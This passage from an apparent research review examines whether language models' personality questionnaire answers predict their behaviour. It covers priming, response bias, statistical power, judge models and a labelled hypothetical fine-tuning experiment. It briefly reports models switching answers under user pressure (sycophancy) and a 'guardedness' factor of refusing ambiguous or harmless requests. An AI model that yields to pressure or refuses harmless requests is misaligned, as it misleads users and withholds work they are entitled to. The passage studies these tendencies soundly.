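The researchers calculated the correlation between questionnaire scores and task choices within each model, then averaged across models. For the card, sycophancy and honesty tasks, the highest Big Five correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed significant correlations, where about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign. Questions about the exact behavior correlated much more strongly with choices on the same three tasks, at 0.22 to 0.67.

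| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence ratings) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (moral dilemmas) | 0.47 | -0.07 | 0.59 | -0.02 |
| Risk-taking (card task) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping (word pairs) | -0.59 | -0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The first two columns of numbers show the correlation between models' answers to the behavior-specific questions and their behavior. The last two show how strongly a model's answers and choices in one arrangement correlated with those in the other.

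Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the Big Five is not entirely fair. The new questions name a policy and the behavioral score measures agreement with that policy, while the Big Five Inventory mentions no policy. The researchers accept this difference because they want to know whether specific questions help.

The scoring can also create a correlation when a model's behavior never changes. For example, if a model always makes stereotyped word pairs, its word pairs might score 0.2 for agreement with the policy "categorize without bias" and 0.8 for agreement with "go with your first intuition". If the model rates its intention to follow these policies at 5 and 3, respectively, the correlation between intention and behavior is -1, because the higher intention goes with the lower score.

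This may explain much of the correlation of -0.59 for stereotyping. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who show more of a bias because they try hard to suppress it. But the correlation could also arise without any such effort, if models endorsed unbiased judgment and still made stereotyped pairs. Their words and behavior would still not match, but this would not be evidence that stronger intentions lead to more stereotyping.

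The researchers ran a check that largely avoids this problem. For each setting, they correlated the difference between a model's answers under the two policies with the difference in its behavior. A constant preference for one policy can't produce a correlation in this test. The correlation was 0.16 for stereotyping. It fell from 0.47 to -0.02 for sycophancy and rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card task. The check does not work for honesty because its two policies, keeping confidence accurate and keeping it stable, are not opposites.

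The card task therefore gives the clearest evidence that specific questions can predict how a model's choices change. The larger figures for honesty and sycophancy are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect fixed differences between the policies.

### Priming by the model's own answers

When a model answers a questionnaire and does a task in the same conversation, it can read its earlier answers while it makes its choices. If it has just rated independent judgment highly, that text may influence its choices much as an instruction would. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming. Alternatively, training may have produced a stable state in the model that affects both its answers and its choices, even when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations.

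To distinguish these explanations, the researchers moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations with the same settings. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to -0.07. The models' behavior changed much more than their self-descriptions, which still resembled those from the first arrangement, so a change in self-description was probably not the main reason for the drop.

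Three models almost stopped switching after questions about independent judgment. For these models, the correlation between behavior in the two arrangements was about -0.9, so settings with more switching in one arrangement tended to have less in the other. This is strong evidence that the questions primed the models' behavior. If a developer asks a model whether it will resist pressure and then tests it in the same chat, the test may be measuring the effect of the question.

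The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53, but the average is misleading. Three models had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or less. A few models may have a stable link between attitude and confidence ratings, but this was not typical. Even in those models, the link could partly come from a fixed preference for one of the two policies.

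Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation. The large Qwen model's correlation fell from 0.72 to -0.14. A version of this model had the highest match rate in the work by Han and colleagues, who gave the questionnaire and tasks in separate conversations. A model that seems consistent in one design may therefore seem inconsistent in another.

Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 different characters. Self-descriptions became more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-description and behavior did not return in any model that had lost it, and the honesty correlation fell further, to 0.38.

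### What do differences in questionnaire answers measure?

A questionnaire score cannot predict behavior well if the differences between models' answers have little to do with the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) examined this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* by treating each of 56 instruction-tuned models as a single respondent. Forty-six had openly available weights and 10 were proprietary, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered every item in a new conversation, at a temperature of zero so that random sampling would not affect the answer.

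The researchers used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. They also used 24 self-report and behavioral measures from the risk study by Frey and colleagues, along with that study's human data.

Their method separates a trait from a response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labeled option whatever the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, let θ be a respondent's trait level and b its response bias. Ignoring random error, its average answers before any flipping are:

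ordinary items: θ + b

reversed items: 6 − θ + b

For example, if a model averages 4.2 on the ordinary items and 3.8 on the reversed ones, its estimated bias is 1.0 and its estimated trait level is 3.2, close to the midpoint. This bias is half the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measure.

When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on ordinary items have low averages on reversed ones. When they differ mainly in bias, the two averages rise together. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages, the share of the differences due to bias is:

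bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was -0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations remained strongly positive when Meyer and colleagues excluded those models. Some models tended to give high answers and others low ones, so a general habit of agreeing with users cannot explain the pattern.

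Second, the bias was smaller in more capable models. Among open models, it declined only weakly with size, and the decline was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

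Third, how reliable an instrument appeared depended almost entirely on its proportion of reversed items. Across the 29 instruments, this proportion correlated -0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, compared with -0.41 in people. When few or no items were reversed, models' answers gave a Cronbach's α of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally suggest an excellent scale. But a model that tends to choose high numbers will look consistent on such items regardless of their content. When about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

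The behavioral tasks showed the same pattern. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favors B will look consistently risk-seeking. When the risky lottery is sometimes A and sometimes B, the model's apparent preference for risk disappears. On one task with balanced labels, α was -0.52.

Finally, a model's apparent profile depended on which items the researchers used. They calculated one profile from the ordinary items and another from the reversed ones, after flipping the answers. The two profiles were close for the average person but often far apart for models, including leading ones such as GPT-5.4. The bias behind these differences averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. This comparison favors humans, because averaging thousands of people removes most individual quirks. Still, the choice of items alone could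 make many of these models look more or less neurotic.

### How much of this bias reaches a trait score?

The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences in how models use the answer scale, and it does not apply directly to a normal trait score. Flipping the reversed items cancels some of the bias. If a proportion p of the items is reversed, the model's average score is:

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The IPIP-NEO has 33 ordinary and 27 reversed neuroticism items, so a tenth of the bias remains in the score. Under the assumptions of Meyer and colleagues, bias would account for about 5% of the differences between models' neuroticism scores. The Big Five Inventory reverses three of its eight extraversion items, which leaves a quarter of the bias. If bias is as dominant on this scale as on the IPIP-NEO extraversion scale, it would account for about 37% of the differences. On a scale with no reversed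 items, it would account for nearly all of them.

The description of models' profiles as "largely a measurement artifact" is therefore most convincing for one-sided scales. Balanced questionnaires remove the bias, but they leave only small trait differences between models, which are hard to relate to any other measure.

Meyer and colleagues did not correlate questionnaire scores with choices in tasks, so their work does not directly test whether the scores predict the choices. It does suggest how the two could agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to personality. A model that favors large numbers might score high on a scale where high ratings always indicate risk-taking and also turn over many cards in a task, which would look like a consistent taste for risk. A bias that affects only the questionnaire could hide a real relation. A developer should balance the items and the task options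 before interpreting either result.

### How many independent models does a test need?

To see how many models a researcher would need to find a correlation of 0.20, about the upper end for a trait and one behavior in people, it helps to convert r with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent respondents, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). An 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level requires z to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For r = 0.20, z is 0.203, so n must be about 3 + (2.8/0.203)², or 194. The probability that the observed correlation has the right sign is approximately Φ(z√(n − 3)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

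| Independent models | Smallest r with 80% power | Right sign if true r = 0.10 | Right sign if true r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.76 | 61% | 72% |
| 12 | 0.73 | 62% | 73% |
| 56 | 0.37 | 77% | 93% |
| 194 | 0.20 | 92% | Over 99% |

With 12 models, a researcher could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.73 or higher, far above 0.20. If the true correlation were 0.10 for every pair of trait and task, only about 62% of the observed correlations would have the right sign, compared with 50% if no relation existed. Han and colleagues had a clear expectation for 28 pairs. Even if these were independent, chance alone would often produce match rates from 32% to 68%. A comparison across 12 models could therefore hardly distinguish human-like models from models whose scores and choices are unrelated.

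Real models are also less independent than assumed in the table. Eight of the 12 models were from the LLaMA or Qwen families, and models from one developer probably share training data and methods. Meyer and colleagues also counted different-sized models from one family as separate respondents.

### Why repeated runs do not solve the problem

Twelve models with 27 runs each give 324 results for each task, but measuring 12 people 27 times would not give a psychologist 324 people. Repeated runs make the average for each model more precise without adding any models. A rough estimate of the effective number of respondents for a correlation across all the runs is:

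effective number = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ab)

Here m is the number of models, k is the number of runs per model, and a and b are the shares of the variation in the questionnaire score and the task score that come from differences between models. The formula assumes the two scores are unrelated within each model. Kocielnik and colleagues found shares of up to about 0.5 for Big Five scores and about 0.8 for the honesty task. With those values, 324 runs count as only about 28 independent respondents.

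Han and colleagues avoided some of this problem by estimating coefficients separately for each model. These coefficients show whether one model's answers and choices vary together when someone changes the temperature or a short system prompt, but not whether an agreeable model behaves differently from a disagreeable one. For example, a model that rated its agreeableness at 4.5 every time and always switched to the user's answer would show no correlation across its runs, because nothing would vary. But if another model always rated itself at 3 and never switched, the scores would perfectly predict the difference between the two models.

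Even when a model's trait scores vary from run to run, they may vary only slightly. Han and colleagues found that instruction training reduced the variability of Big Five answers by about 40%. If one model's scores varied only a third as much as people's, a correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.07, by the formula for a change in spread given earlier. That is close to the best Big Five figures from Kocielnik and colleagues, although nobody has shown that the spread was reduced by this amount.

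Their figures are also too imprecise to support a claim that questionnaire scores don't predict choices. The correlation between neuroticism and the card task was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.10 to 0.15. An interval of the same width around 0.07 would reach about 0.19, and a correlation of that size would be ordinary in people.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the averages of their 11 models in a secondary analysis. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected. But models with higher openness scores showed more stereotyping, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Both results were statistically significant, but 11 models are too few for much confidence in either.

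### Which conclusions survive

Han and colleagues are right to warn that a developer cannot safely infer from a model's Big Five scores how it will handle risk, stereotypes, uncertainty or disagreement in these tasks. But their results do not show that models lack the relation between traits and behavior found in people, because the comparison across models had too little statistical power and the comparison within models mostly tested the effect of small changes in settings.

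The researchers changed the prompt themselves and compared the results, so their finding about the agreeable prompt does not depend on a weak correlation across models. For the prompts and models they tested, the agreeable prompt changed self-reports a lot but switching only a little. This does not show how the prompt would change other agreeable behaviors, such as giving up turns to help another agent.

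The evidence for priming is also strong, because the sycophancy results changed so much when the researchers separated the conversations. The advantage of questions about specific behavior is less certain. The best evidence for it comes from the card task, where the correlation was weak once the model could no longer see its answers.

The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found is large enough to detect with 56 models. The confidence intervals for the models' correlations between ordinary and reversed items were entirely above 0.40, whereas the human correlations were strongly negative. Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state, so trained or prompted versions might differ more in the traits themselves.

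Even a sample of 56 models would be too small to detect a correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior in a single task if it were only as large as those found in humans. The sample might be enough to detect a correlation with average behavior across about twenty varied tasks, if the models were independent, the questionnaires were balanced and each task was run in a separate conversation.

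## Do models' everyday replies match their questionnaire scores?

Several research groups have moved from laboratory tasks, such as turning over cards or pairing words with social groups, to the replies models give when people ask them to plan a trip, comment on an essay or advise them about a quarrel. They did so because few people ask a chatbot to do the laboratory tasks, and because a questionnaire score could predict how a model handles ordinary requests even if it doesn't predict the model's choices in a card game.

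Ordinary replies are harder to score than the card task, which ends in a number. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a friend's weekly cinema outing, for example, has no built-in agreeableness score. Researchers have calculated how likely a model is to write replies that agreeable people identify with, asked people or other models to rate its replies, checked which of two actions it recommends, and asked users for their impressions after a chat.

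### The probability of replies that people identify with

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five possible replies. To build the collection, researchers had 681 people fill in questionnaires and rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply is tagged "agreeableness" if those ratings correlated at least 0.30 with the raters' agreeableness scores. The tag therefore means that agreeable people identify with the reply, even if it doesn't sound agreeable.

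The researchers gave the queries to eight open models and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, so the log-probability of a reply is a sum:

log P(reply) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + ...

To score a model on a trait, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies tagged with that trait, first within each query and then across queries. They ranked the five traits by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the questionnaire.

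Summing the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens gives longer replies lower scores. If every token has a log-probability of -1, a 30-token reply scores -30 and a 60-token reply scores -60, so a trait can rank high just because its tagged replies are short. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token, and their main conclusion held.

The 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 10-item version of it ranked the traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The rank correlation between the 44-item questionnaire and the replies was only 0.26, and for the 10-item version it was 0.11. The difference between 0.77 and these lower figures is statistically significant, but the 0.26 itself is very uncertain. With five traits, the rank correlation is

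ρ = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 20

Correlations between two random orders would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The eight models' correlations ranged from -0.50 to 0.90, and a rough 95% interval for their average is -0.17 to 0.70. The largest Qwen model's replies had a correlation of 0.90 with the long questionnaire but only 0.05 with the short one.

Conscientiousness never ranked higher in a model's replies than in its answers to the long questionnaire. However, this comparison only ranks traits within each model, so it can't show whether a model with a higher questionnaire score for agreeableness than another also writes more agreeable replies.

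Song and colleagues used the human data to check whether the questionnaires and the tagged replies measure different things. They estimated the links between traits and replies from four fifths of the participants, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. People gave higher similarity ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire scores (p = 0.001). So if a model's questionnaire answers meant what a person's answers mean, its scores should have some relation to its replies.

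The human check differs slightly from the models' test, though. People rated replies that someone else had written, whereas the researchers measured how likely the models were to write them. An agreeable person may recognize herself in a kind reply she would never have thought of. Asking the models for similarity ratings too would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

### Can models tell what an item measures?

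To find out how easily models recognize what an item measures, Song and colleagues showed seven models an item and the definition of a trait, and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true matches that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

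The average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the 44-item inventory and 0.09 for the realistic queries and replies, which also had tags for personal values. Larger models recognized questionnaire items better than smaller ones but did no better on the replies.

The low figure for replies is unsurprising, because the tags come from correlations among hundreds of people and the wording need not reveal them. Human readers might not guess them either. The high figure for questionnaire items matters more, because it shows that models have the information they need to answer according to the trait's reputation.

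The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the change and 24% afterwards, compared with about 9% for random groupings of the items. Consistency fell in all eight models, and questionnaires agreed better with replies on average.

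This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models' answers look more consistent. The rewriting may also have made some items narrower, since a person can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in the room. Giving the new items to people would show how much of the drop in consistency comes from this narrowing.

Grouping the replies by trait explained no more of the variation in their log-probabilities than grouping them at random. A model that was likely to write one agreeable reply was not especially likely to write the others. Song and colleagues think this suggests that the consistency in the questionnaires comes largely from their wording. But log-probabilities also vary with a reply's length and subject, which could hide a modest effect of the trait.

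### Human ratings, and what they mean for talkativeness

Another possible reason for the gap is that the Big Five, which describe people, may not suit models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras therefore used questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. To compare the five resulting factors with behavior, he had 25 models answer 20 everyday prompts five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of them. Three language models also rated the replies, but none rated those from its own developer's models.

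| Factor | Typical of a high score | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Withholds judgment | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
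| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations across the 25 models. On average, self-reports correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.18). The two still did not match when the questionnaire used new items better suited to models.

Guardedness is the most convincing negative result because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Their reliability of 0.62 would allow a correlation of up to about 0.79 (the square root of 0.62), but the actual correlation was -0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it much more guarded.

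Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is substantial given how unreliable the ratings were. Correcting for this by dividing by 0.56, the square root of the ratings' reliability, gives about 0.71. But the confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from -0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

Models' self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how much they wrote. It correlated with word count at only 0.12, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings of the models' verbosity. These figures imply that self-reports and people's ratings would still correlate at about 0.39 among models that wrote equally long replies, so something other than length must connect them. Contreras suggests that people notice whether the user asked for the extra text. A 400-word answer to a request for a full report isn't verbose in this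 sense, but a 60-word answer with two disclaimers might be.

This matters for the developer who wants to use talkativeness as a test of extraversion. If her model agrees that it is talkative but writes replies of ordinary length, the self-description could still be right in the sense that the model adds things users didn't ask for. But many such additions would not confirm extraversion either, because they could be disclaimers or preambles, which are hardly sociable. She should count words and separately ask people whether the model brought up subjects of its own or kept the conversation going. These ratings would come closer to what "talkative" means for a person, and she could use the word counts to check whether raters were simply reacting to length.

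### Why model judges can mislead

Language models cost less than human raters, so many researchers use them to rate replies. In Contreras's work, the model judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, about twice the correlation for human raters. A developer who used such a judge to measure her model's verbosity would learn little more than how long its replies were.

Abstract qualities may be harder to check. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. If Contreras had used only model judges, he might have concluded that the questionnaire measured this factor quite well. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation between self-descriptions and the model judges' ratings, so the usual corrections for judges that favor long answers would not have helped.

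A possible explanation is that developers train both the judges and the rated models to be good assistants, which gives them the same standard for an engaged reply. In that case, adding judges would not help, because they could all make the same mistake. The evidence for a shared bias is only suggestive, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.04) in one test on 25 models, with no correction for the other comparisons.

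Model judges can also be too generous. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, had experts and two model judges rate 30 invented situations that a police officer might face. The experts gave them an average of 3.83 out of 5 for realism, while a GPT model gave them an average of 5.00, so its ratings couldn't help researchers find the unrealistic ones.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to correct such habits by matching the judge's scores to the distribution of human scores. For example, a reply at the judge's 80th percentile gets a score from around the 80th percentile for people. This fixes an average that is too high or a range that is too narrow. It does not change which of two replies scores higher, so if the judge gives replies higher warmth scores just for being longer, the corrected scores will have the same error.

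Model judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked a judge only which of two actions a reply recommended. They checked 100 random cases by hand and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 3%.

### Tests that ask for advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues built a framework called STAR that turns questionnaire statements into situational judgment tests. They started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. These are not Big Five traits, although assertiveness is a facet of extraversion and empathy is close to agreeableness. The researchers removed statements that could not become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the other 155 to begin "I recommend that...".

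A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. 2,262 dilemmas remained after three people checked each one. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this case preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

The researchers sampled 20 replies to each dilemma from each of 25 models and compared the recommendations with how the models rated the rewritten statements. For this comparison, they used only dilemmas that divided human opinion, since a sensible model might go against its usual advice when one action is plainly better. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often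 didn't show more of it in their advice.

The contrast over impulsiveness is less striking than it looks, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half the dilemmas. If the dilemmas make the impulsive action attractive, a fairly cautious adviser could recommend it 60% of the time. How the models rank on each measure is better evidence, because comparing rankings doesn't require matching the two scales.

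Even the order may be hard to predict from a questionnaire because the models' advice differed so little. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply to each dilemma from each of ten models from different families. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, on average more than 90% of a single model's replies recommended the same action, as did at least 83% of the replies from the ten models.

There is also no human correlation for comparison, because the researchers did not relate the human judges' preferred actions in the dilemmas to the judges' own impulsiveness scores. A test on people could show whether self-descriptions predict advice on these dilemmas at all.

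### Does recommending an action count as doing it?

The rewritten statements in Taubenfeld and colleagues' test are about how the model advises people, so a mismatch between its answers to them and its actual advice is direct evidence that the model describes its own advice badly.

The same advice is much weaker evidence about whether the model is impulsive. An impulsive model might tell every user to think twice and still start deleting files before it has read the whole request.

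The format also makes the advice less like an everyday reply. The prompt limited models to two sentences and required them to recommend exactly one action. Without the requirement to pick one, most models often replied that both actions were possible. Declining to make a hurried choice is arguably less impulsive than making one, so the requirement may have removed some of the caution indicated by the models' questionnaire scores.

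In Yost and colleagues' tests, the model plays a police officer and picks one of six actions. Each action represents one trait in HEXACO, a six-trait personality framework that adds honesty–humility to traits similar to the Big Five. The model neither performs the action nor advises a real person to take it, so its choice is close to another form of self-description. Across characters, scores on these tests correlated with answers to a HEXACO questionnaire at 0.25 to 0.35.

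These correlations are about as high as one would expect between a trait and varied behaviors in people. But the scores are hard to interpret because each situation offers one action per trait, so an officer who is both agreeable and conscientious can show only one of these traits at a time. If each trait's score is the share of times the model picks that trait's action, the six shares must add up to 1. If the shares also have equal variances, the average correlation between them is -0.20, whatever the officer's personality. Yost and colleagues use a more elaborate statistical model, but it is still based on only one choice per situation.

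They argue that the tests are better than self-report because they predict other results more strongly. For agreeableness, the test scores correlated 0.70 with EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.51 for the questionnaire. But EmoBench, like the trait tests, has models choose between options in described situations, so some of this advantage may come from the shared format. Characters like the "Avoider", a disengaged officer who scored extremely low on EmoBench and several of the trait tests, could also raise the correlation.

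Even small changes in format can affect the results. Contreras tested 25 models with both ordinary statements and four-option scenarios about the same tendencies. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07. Questionnaire scores that match behavior in one situational test may therefore not match behavior in a different kind, let alone in free conversation.

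### What users notice

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, compared chatbots' questionnaire answers with users' ratings of their personalities. They designed 500 GPT-4o chatbots with different personalities and recruited 500 users. Each user did one of five kinds of task with a chatbot and then rated its personality.

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and users' ratings |
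|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Openness | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 |

Chatbots' scores on different questionnaires for the same trait correlated at about 0.85, much more strongly than they did with users' ratings. Zou and colleagues describe the correlations with users' ratings as weak and conclude that self-report is a doubtful way to check whether a chatbot has the personality it was designed to have.

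The correlations are still clearly above zero. With 500 chatbots, the 95% interval for extraversion is about 0.11 to 0.28. If one of two chatbots describes itself as more agreeable, users would also find it more agreeable about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for extraversion. These results are better than most from laboratory tasks, but the chatbots were instructed to have different personalities, which should make agreement easier to find.

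A single user's impression of a chatbot is also a noisy measure. If its reliability were 0.30, a correlation of 0.20 would rise to about 0.37 if the impression were perfectly reliable. Having several people talk to each chatbot would show how much of the weak correlation comes from noise in users' impressions rather than from the questionnaires.

Extraversion had the lowest correlation, which is surprising. Contreras cites research on people which found that self-ratings and other people's ratings agree best for traits that are easy to see and not strongly good or bad, and extraversion fits this description well. Chatbots may differ because they answer every message and keep to the user's task, so a reserved chatbot has few chances to be quiet.

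Ziang Xiao, one of the researchers, argues in Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* that how users see a chatbot matters more than how the chatbot describes itself. That is reasonable for a company that wants its chatbot to seem friendly, but less helpful for predicting what the chatbot will do when nobody is watching. People's impressions can also rest on the wrong cues. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that observers took hedging as a sign of openness.

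### Which method suits which trait?

Users' impressions currently give the best evidence on agreeableness. Much of the trait shows in how someone treats the person they are talking to, and the correlation of 0.58 is the highest that any of these methods has produced between Big Five self-reports and ordinary conversation. It is better evidence about how a model speaks to users than about how generous it is.

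Human ratings of many replies are probably the best way to measure a model's extraversion, if the raters judge initiative and sociability separately from reply length. A model's advice about assertiveness is a poor substitute because it concerns what the user should do.

Tagged replies look most useful for openness. The tags depend on which replies open people identify with, so they avoid observers' mistaken ideas about what openness sounds like. Song and colleagues did not find a close match between models' questionnaire scores and such replies, but a researcher could still use the method to compare a model before and after training.

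None of these methods measures conscientiousness well. A user can't tell from one polished answer whether the model checked its figures, and a model may recommend careful planning without doing any. Keeping a promise through a long task, as in the earlier expenses example, would be better evidence than any rating of a short reply.

Neuroticism is also difficult to measure. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models described themselves as less neurotic than their choices and explanations suggested, while people showed almost no such difference. This is a reason to distrust low self-reported neuroticism in models, although the size of the gap depends on a model judge and on how the researchers adjusted its scores. Users' ratings do not depend on a model judge, and their correlation of 0.33 with self-report suggests that they contain some information about neuroticism. They would be more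 informative after conversations that give the model a reason to sound worried, which most everyday requests do not.

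## Does giving a model a trait change the behaviors that go with it?

Most tests so far compare models that already differ, or compare runs of the same model. A researcher who deliberately changes a trait can learn more, because she knows what she did to produce the difference between two versions. But training a model toward a trait also changes other things, such as reply length, so comparing the model before and after training isn't enough.

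### A test for a conscientious model

Suppose the developer wants her model to be conscientious. She collects 2,000 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for an exam or organize a move, and pairs each with a reply that an orderly, dependable person might give. Fine-tuning the model on these replies produces a high version. She compares it with four others:

- the original model
- a low version, fine-tuned on disorganized, halfhearted replies to the same requests
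- a neutral version, fine-tuned on replies to the same requests that show neither tendency
- the original model with the persona prompt "You are orderly, thorough and dependable"

The neutral version controls for the effects of fine-tuning itself, which can change a model's tone or make it forget things whatever the training text is about. If the high and neutral versions improve equally, the conscientious content of the replies made no difference. All three sets of replies should be equally long and correct, since a low set full of mistakes would simply teach the model to make mistakes. Handa, Wu and colleagues balanced the high and low responses in their data for a similar reason in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering fairly.

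The developer also has to check that the low version scores low. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, told six models that they had a high or low level of a trait, then gave them a 50-item questionnaire. GPT-4o mini scored 5.00 for conscientiousness in the high setting and 1.00 in the low one, as far apart as the scale allows. Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.58 and 3.36, so even its low setting was above the midpoint. If those two versions of Claude behaved alike, it might be because the prompt changed the trait too little.

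The developer then tests three behaviors, ordered from most to least similar to the training text. First, she gives the model new requests of the same kind and records the share of replies that contain a step-by-step plan. Second, she gives it the dull job of sorting 100 receipts and lets it stop at any point. Third, she repeats the earlier expenses task, with its promised running totals, and scores it as before.

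She also needs behaviors that conscientiousness should not affect. These include adding up figures, which tests ability, and the group chat, shared turns, essay subjects and rechecking tasks described earlier, which test the other four traits.

All the numbers in the table are invented. They are percentages, and each pair gives the high version's score followed by the low version's.

| Behavior | Original | Neutral | Change of style | Change in quality | Trait-like change |
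|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in replies (near) | 40 | 42 | 85 / 15 | 58 / 24 | 80 / 15 |
| Receipts sorted (further) | 60 | 60 | 61 / 59 | 74 / 41 | 78 / 38 |
| Promised totals written (far) | 50 | 49 | 50 / 51 | 63 / 33 | 64 / 35 |
| Sums added correctly | 80 | 79 | 80 / 79 | 89 / 62 | 80 / 78 |
| Speaking in a group chat | 70 | 71 | 70 / 72 | 79 / 55 | 71 / 69 |
| Turns given up to help | 30 | 31 | 31 / 30 | 39 / 18 | 32 / 29 |
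| Unusual essay subjects | 50 | 49 | 50 / 48 | 58 / 37 | 48 / 51 |
| Rechecking after criticism | 12 | 12 | 13 / 12 | 16 / 5 | 14 / 11 |

If training changes only the model's style, the high-trait version writes many more plans but is no better at finishing a job or keeping a promise. A developer who read only its replies to new requests would think the training had worked very well.

A change in quality is harder to recognize because it looks much like a trait-like change on the three conscientious behaviors. In both cases, the high version keeps its promise about 30 points more often than the low one. The two changes differ in the other rows. When quality changes, the low version also adds poorly, says less in the chat and helps less, perhaps because it has learned to put little effort into anything. These scores stay about the same when the change is trait-like.

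Real results would be less clear-cut. Traits overlap somewhat in people, so a conscientious version that was also slightly more helpful would not be a failure. The persona prompt would also help interpret a trait-like result. If the prompt raised plans to 82% but promised totals only to 52%, the training would have taught the model something that a one-sentence instruction did not.

Some differences will be due to chance. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

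√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

With 200 tasks each, the 15-point difference between the trait-like high version (64%) and the neutral version (49%) has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance variation across tasks is unlikely to explain it. But fine-tuning a model twice on the same data also produces different models. If repeated training runs differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error rises to about 10 points, and the difference could easily be luck. Training each version five times would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

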